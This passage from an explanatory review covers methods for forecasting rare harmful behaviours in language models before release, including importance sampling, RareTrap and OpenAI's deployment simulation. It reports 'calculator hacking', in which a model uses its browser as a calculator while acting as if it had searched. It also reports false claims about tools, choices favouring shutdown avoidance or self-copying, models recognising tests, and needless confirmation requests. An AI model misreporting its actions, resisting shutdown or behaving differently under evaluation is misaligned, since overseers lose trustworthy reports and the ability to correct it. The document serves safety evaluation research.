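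The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, runs ordinary prompts, records the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token, and extrapolates from them, without looking for a prompt that triggers the event. The better of two such methods splits each record into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the event requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each of which occurs once in 10,000 prompts. The sample contains about six or seven of each but probably no record with both. If the parts are independent, the recombined records give the right answer, one in 100 million. If the unusual parts tend to occur together, the estimate is too low.

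Both search methods gave better estimates than either form of extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into one of $2^{256}$ random-looking outputs. Nobody can find an input that produces a given output, so a search would give an estimate of zero. Treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of about $1/2^{256}$.

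The test did not closely resemble the failures that worry developers. It concerned a single output token, which a developer could simply block, whereas a harmful answer usually takes many tokens and can be worded in many ways. Unlike real prompts, the test prompts were also strings of independent tokens.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

To compare such methods, researchers need a score for how wrong an estimate is. The squared error is unsuitable. If the true probability is one in a billion and the estimate is one in a million, the estimate is 1,000 times too high, but its squared error is only about $10^{-12}$. Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

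$$L(p, \hat p) = \frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

This loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often return. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. To fit the curve, they needed the true probabilities, which a tester normally doesn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a more general loss that needs no such adjustment:

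$$L(p, \hat p) = \int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ controls how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it treats the two kinds of error almost equally. Multiplying by $p^{\alpha-2}$ then makes errors comparable across probabilities of different sizes. The table shows the losses for a true probability of one in a million.

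| Loss | Estimate 10 times too low | Estimate 10 times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $8.1 \times 10^{-13}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{-11}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | infinite |
| New loss, $\alpha = 1.5$, $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1,065 |

A single estimate of zero therefore counts as much as about 360 tenfold errors. The researcher picks $\varepsilon$, and making it 100 times smaller would make this penalty about ten times larger.

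The choice of loss changed which method did best on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Parulekar and Liu added a method that also works on the numbers inside the model. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, extrapolation did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate, which this loss penalizes less. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer a method that errs on the high side, while one who has to investigate every alarm may prefer the method with less bias.

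### Learning which prompts fail

Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to readable prompts: school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Their method depends on a few of these values causing most of the failures, as the fraction 2/7 did in the juggling problems. They use the *cross-entropy method*, which learns the altered distribution in rounds. It starts by drawing every name and number equally often. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in problems the model got wrong. Once the distribution has settled, the tester draws problems from it and weights the failures as before.

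The altered distribution shouldn't concentrate too heavily on the known failures. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of problems, and 82% of the failures involve 2/7, which appears in a tenth of all problems. If the tester draws 2/7 in 80% of problems, failures become 6.6 times as common, but the number of problems needed for a given precision falls by only 9%. The other failures are so rare in the sample, and have such large weights, that they add nearly as much noise as the method removes. Drawing 2/7 in 40% of problems makes failures only 3.4 times as common but cuts the number of problems needed by more than half. Kim and colleagues limit the weights by mixing in some problems from the original distribution. If these make up a share $\lambda$ of the draws, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$.

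In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one type of problem, the method needed 156 times fewer model calls than direct sampling. The reduction was usually larger when failures were more concentrated. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on another type of problem, it rose from 3.7 times with a majority vote among 4 answers to 16.4 times with a vote among 16. This is because voting removes random errors and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong.

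The paper's title refers to "five nines", or 99.999% reliability, but the failure rates it measures are roughly between 0.1% and 0.01%. It excludes combinations of model and problem with too few failures for a reliable estimate. The method also must find some failures before it can learn anything. At the five-nines failure rate of one in 100,000, a round of 1,000 problems has a 1% chance of containing a failure, so the distribution would usually not change.

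### Subset simulation

If a behaviour has degrees of severity, the tester can learn from mild cases before seeing any severe ones. *Subset simulation* sets a series of rising thresholds and estimates the chance of reaching each one from the one before. If $F_1$ is a mild event, $F_2$ a worse one within it, and so on up to the target event $F_m$, then

$$\Pr(F_m) = \Pr(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m} \Pr(F_j \mid F_{j-1})$$

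Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this idea in a method called RareTrap. It needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial services. The main behaviour they study is *over-generation*, meaning a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing time. For the model Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the procedure was as follows:

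1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each response. The longest 10% of responses had at least 637 tokens.
2. Keep the 100 prompts that led to these responses and create 900 more through a chain of small changes, rejecting any change that brings the response below 637 tokens. The longest 10% of responses in this new set had at least 1,267 tokens.
3. Repeat the process from those 100 prompts. In this set, 93% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens.

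The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.0093, based on 2,800 model responses. The median response length was 375 tokens in the first set and 739 among the new prompts in the second. In the third, it reached 20,003 tokens, the limit at which the researchers cut responses off.

At this probability the method isn't much better than counting, since 2,800 direct samples would contain about 26 cases. The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes six steps of 0.1 each, or 5,500 responses. If the samples at each step were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need 18.5 million responses to match it. In practice the error is larger, because prompts made by small changes to earlier prompts resemble one another.

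The method works best if the mild cases lead towards the severe ones. The chain may never reach the prompts that cause endless responses if they have nothing in common with those that cause moderately long ones.

Changing a prompt slightly also requires a way to measure small changes in text. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and converts them with a fixed formula into 40 tokens from a chosen model's vocabulary, so a small change in the numbers replaces only some of the tokens. The formula also defines the population of prompts to which the probability applies.

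### What RareTrap found

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for over-generation and extreme repetition. They built the prompts from the vocabulary of the small model Qwen3-0.6B and, for eight of the ten, also from the tested model's own vocabulary. All ten showed both behaviours. With the Qwen3-0.6B prompts, the estimated probability of over-generation ranged from 0.0013 for a recent Nemotron model to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 of its prompts. The table shows how much some estimates depended on the source of the prompts.

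| Model | Over-generation, prompts from Qwen3-0.6B | Over-generation, prompts from the model's own vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.0093 | 0.545 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 0.305 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.090 | 0.019 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 0.0033 |

The paper describes the changes as up to two orders of magnitude. The largest in its main results is a factor of 59, for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Neither source always gives the higher estimate. The estimates also vary with prompt length. For Qwen3-14B, the estimate was 0.010 with 20-token prompts and 0.0009 with 80-token prompts.

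The researchers also tested two commercial models from early 2026, each at a high reasoning setting. The estimated probability of a response reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text. The comparison also reflects the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the initial random prompts for Claude. If the estimate counted every blocked prompt as a short response, the rate among unblocked prompts would be nearly four times 0.0003.

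To check the method's accuracy, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times on each of four combinations of model, prompt source and behaviour. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. This check is only possible where direct sampling also works, and the researchers claim accuracy only within that range. Single runs can have large errors. In a further test, the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 was 0.015 at a threshold of 100,000 tokens and 0.0093 at 20,000. For a fixed population of prompts, the probability can't rise with the threshold, because every response that reaches 100,000 tokens has already passed 20,000. Qwen3-14B's estimate also nearly doubled when the threshold rose.

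The prompts are nearly meaningless strings of characters from several writing systems. Many responses described them that way but continued anyway. One response from Qwen3.5-9B listed more than 370 things the model might mention being able to write, including "dragon", "phoenix" and "unicorn", and rejected each in turn until it hit the limit. These are real failures, and a developer could use the prompts to test a fix. But people rarely send such strings, so the 1.3% for GPT-5.4 doesn't show how often its users get no answer. Eshra and colleagues present their probabilities as a way to compare models on the same artificial prompts, and make no claim about rates in real use.

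## Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur in use

Before a release, a developer can forecast how often users will run into a failure by extrapolating from the worst prompts in a small test, or by running the new model on past conversations and counting the failures.

### What to forecast

Jones and colleagues consider a model that will receive $n$ requests $x_1, \dots, x_n$ after release. Each request has its own per-prompt probability $p(x_i)$ of producing some behaviour. They forecast three quantities:

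- *Worst-query risk* is the highest per-prompt probability among the requests, $\max_i p(x_i)$.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose per-prompt probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that the behaviour appears at least once if the model answers each request once, $1-\prod_{i}(1-p(x_i))$.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests. One has a 40% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the rest have a 0.01% chance each. The worst-query risk is 40%, the behaviour frequency at a 30% threshold is one in 10,000, and the aggregate risk (the chance of at least one harmful answer) is 78%. If the bad request also had only a 0.01% chance, the worst-query risk would fall to 0.01%, but the aggregate risk would still be 63%, so a model can be more likely than not to give a harmful answer even when each request is very unlikely to produce one.

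### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably not include the kind of prompt that turns up once in 100,000. But it does show how quickly the worst prompt gets worse as the number of prompts grows. To extend that trend, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$, and every score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't exceed 1. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, $\ln S$ follows a straight line with a negative slope $a$:

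$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Then $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, and solving for $Q(n)$ gives

$$-\ln n = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The worst prompt's score therefore rises by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. (The paper prints the last formula with $\ln n - b$, which must be a sign error, because it doesn't follow from the line before. In the example below, it would give a forecast of 0.99 for 10,000 prompts instead of 0.002.)

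Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The last two rows of the table are forecasts.

| Number of prompts | $-\ln p$ | Score $\psi$ | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

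Each step adds 0.41 to the score, which is the same as dividing $-\ln p$ by 1.5.

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.0003, about 50 times lower. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores, which makes the forecast more stable than using two points, but they acknowledge that it still depends on which test prompts happen to be drawn.

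Extreme value theory is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, has a straight tail on this scale. The theory alone doesn't determine which type applies to a particular model. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type because searching through more prompts is a bit like training a model for longer, which improves its predictions along a similar curve. That analogy is fairly loose, so the main support for the method is how well its forecasts turn out.

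The line can be too high or too low. If no wording raises the model's chance of a harmful answer above 1%, the forecast will still exceed 1%, and so be too high, once $n$ is large enough. If one prompt in 50,000 is of a kind that always gets a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including one, so the forecast will probably be too low.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

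Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. They compared the method with a *log-normal* one, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts influenced the forecast as much as the worst ones.

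The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Straight-line fit | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of those misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The straight-line fit was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

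These forecasts mostly concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A single run of the model can measure this, but a real answer could give the same information in many other words. Angell and colleagues criticise the method for relying on such stand-ins. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average factor of 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). Assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst gave an error of a factor of 3 (0.47 powers of ten). But this test covered at most 10,000 prompts, and it would also have counted a warning that mentioned the keyword as harmful.

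The method also worked without hostile users. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, using 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Forecasts of how many system prompts would make it choose the bad answer were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with about 12,600 for the log-normal method. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

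None of the experiments extrapolated beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of requests takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But their forecasts tended to be too high, and this bias grew the further they extrapolated, which is a reason for caution about forecasts that go much further.

### Predicting the worst of many rewordings

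Angell and colleagues tested a simpler forecast, using their importance-sampling estimates of how likely each prompt is to get a harmful answer. They used a random 30% of their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests to predict the rest. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with a probability of at most $\tau$, the predicted chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

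If 1% of the test prompts exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 63%. The predictions matched the results on the remaining prompts well. However, if no test prompt exceeds the threshold, $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the formula gives a chance of zero for any number of new prompts. This method therefore can't forecast behaviour worse than any seen in the test. The straight-line fit is meant to forecast such behaviour.

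The test was also easier than a real forecast. Each request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, so almost certainly all 309 requests had rewordings in both parts. The experiment shows that some rewordings of a request can predict the risk from other rewordings of it, but it doesn't test the method on new requests.

### Replaying conversations with the new model

Extrapolation starts from test prompts that may not resemble what users send. OpenAI's *deployment simulation* starts from conversations that users have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

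1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, keeping everything that came before each message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count each kind with a fixed model grader. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

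The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, made-up facts and false claims about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then replaced them on 20 April with forecasts from an improved simulation. The new forecasts were therefore made after the release, but the team didn't look at the actual rates until the next day, so it couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit them.

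The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

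The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. But it underestimated the rate of *calculator hacking* by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

### Whether the forecasts beat simpler ones

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use hard prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

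That advantage is real but rests on few cases. Three of the hard prompts' six errors concern extremist content. No model produced any on the hard prompts, so those tests showed no change and were counted as wrong. Without those three comparisons, the score is 9 out of 10, against 7 out of 10 for the hard prompts. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, it is 20 against 16.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a forecast of no change would correlate strongly, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulated rates and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates. Both the simulated rates and GPT-5.2's rates have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

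The formal test also found no overall gain over assuming that rates would stay the same ($p = 0.66$). It scored each forecast rate $q$ by how surprising it made the actual count of $K$ cases in $N$ replies:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln q + (N-K)\ln(1-q)\big]$$

Lower scores are better. Misjudging a common behaviour by some factor raises the score more than misjudging a rare one by the same factor, so a few categories largely determined the result. The bad forecasts for made-up facts and calculator hacking cancelled out the good one for false claims about tools. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation would have scored slightly worse.

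Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most, beating the forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But choosing categories by how much they changed puts that forecast at a disadvantage, because it is then off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case. A developer also can't know before release which categories these will be. The simulation is more useful as a warning that something may change than as a replacement for last month's rate.

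### Why forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users send different messages after release. To separate these causes, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $r(5.4)$ be the actual rate, and let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2's conversations. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{simulation}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}}_{\text{messages}}$$

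The two errors can cancel out. If the simulation halves a rate and the old messages double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so differences between the simulation and the product must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service. They say they have since fixed this, but the GPT-5.4 forecasts predate the fix.

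Rates also drift while a model is in use. The typical week-to-week variation under one model was larger than the typical change between successive models, though system prompt updates may explain part of the weekly variation. The most recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts than a sample from a longer period. For the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the team used about seven weeks of conversations, ending on 31 January, more than a month before the release.

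### Finding new and rare behaviours

The third step searches for unlisted misbehaviour, which a count of known categories can't find. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. This behaviour was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. They acknowledge that one fairly common example, found in hindsight, is limited evidence that the search would catch others.

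How rare a behaviour the method can detect depends on the size of the sample. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. Unknown behaviours have to be more common than that to be detected. The researchers assumed that their search would find any new behaviour with at least ten cases in the sample. A sample of 700,000 conversations is almost certain to contain ten cases if the expected number is about 20, which is a rate of one in 35,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a simulation of a million replies.

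### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, may behave better than it would with real users, and forecasts of bad behaviour would then be too low. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, and by checking the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected one.

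| Source of the transcript | Labelled a test | Reasoning about how it is being overseen |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated replies | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 29% |

The labels for the ordinary tests mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Replaying real messages removes these signs, which is a clear advantage over prompts written for testing.

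However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment. In an actual forecast, a new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. The new model might detect the change in style, and the experiment doesn't test for that.

### Simulating tools and using public conversations

A coding agent's task is harder to replay than a chat because the agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

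They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judging model had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the tool simulator, so a stronger judge might still detect differences. The original conversation also helps less when the new model approaches the task differently, and developers may be most interested in those cases.

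Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so the team tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. For kinds of misbehaviour that graders detect partly from the model's private reasoning, hiding that reasoning raised the error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are encouraging for independent testing of chatbots, but WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations and may work less well for other companies' models.

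### What each method can miss

If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on every prompt, replaying 200,000 messages has only an 18% chance of producing at least one case. A tester who can measure probabilities this small on individual prompts would see the risk on every prompt.

Extrapolation also fails if one prompt in a million always produces the behaviour and the rest never do, because a thousand test prompts would almost certainly all have a probability of zero, leaving no line to fit. It works between these extremes, where somewhat risky prompts are more common than very risky ones and can be used to estimate how fast the risk grows.

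Extrapolation also requires the tester to name the behaviour in advance and measure its probability on every prompt. Replaying conversations can reveal an unexpected behaviour and show how common it is among ordinary requests. But it generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't reveal a problem that builds up over several of the new model's own replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts for the categories tracked.

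Both methods assume that future prompts will resemble the ones tested. If a new feature makes requests to edit legal contracts five times as common, failures on those requests become five times as common too, although the model hasn't changed. A developer who expects the shift can reweight the old conversations, but not if the feature attracts requests that nobody has sent before. The WildChat results suggest that forecasts can stay accurate even when ordinary chat changes a good deal, since those conversations were up to three years old. They provide little evidence about attackers, who change their prompts once they learn what a model refuses.

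Combining the methods could reduce some of these weaknesses. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often than they occur in use, then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure per-prompt probabilities after release, so that the forecast reflects the prompts users actually send. The developer could then see the highest probability rising before the first harmful answer appears.
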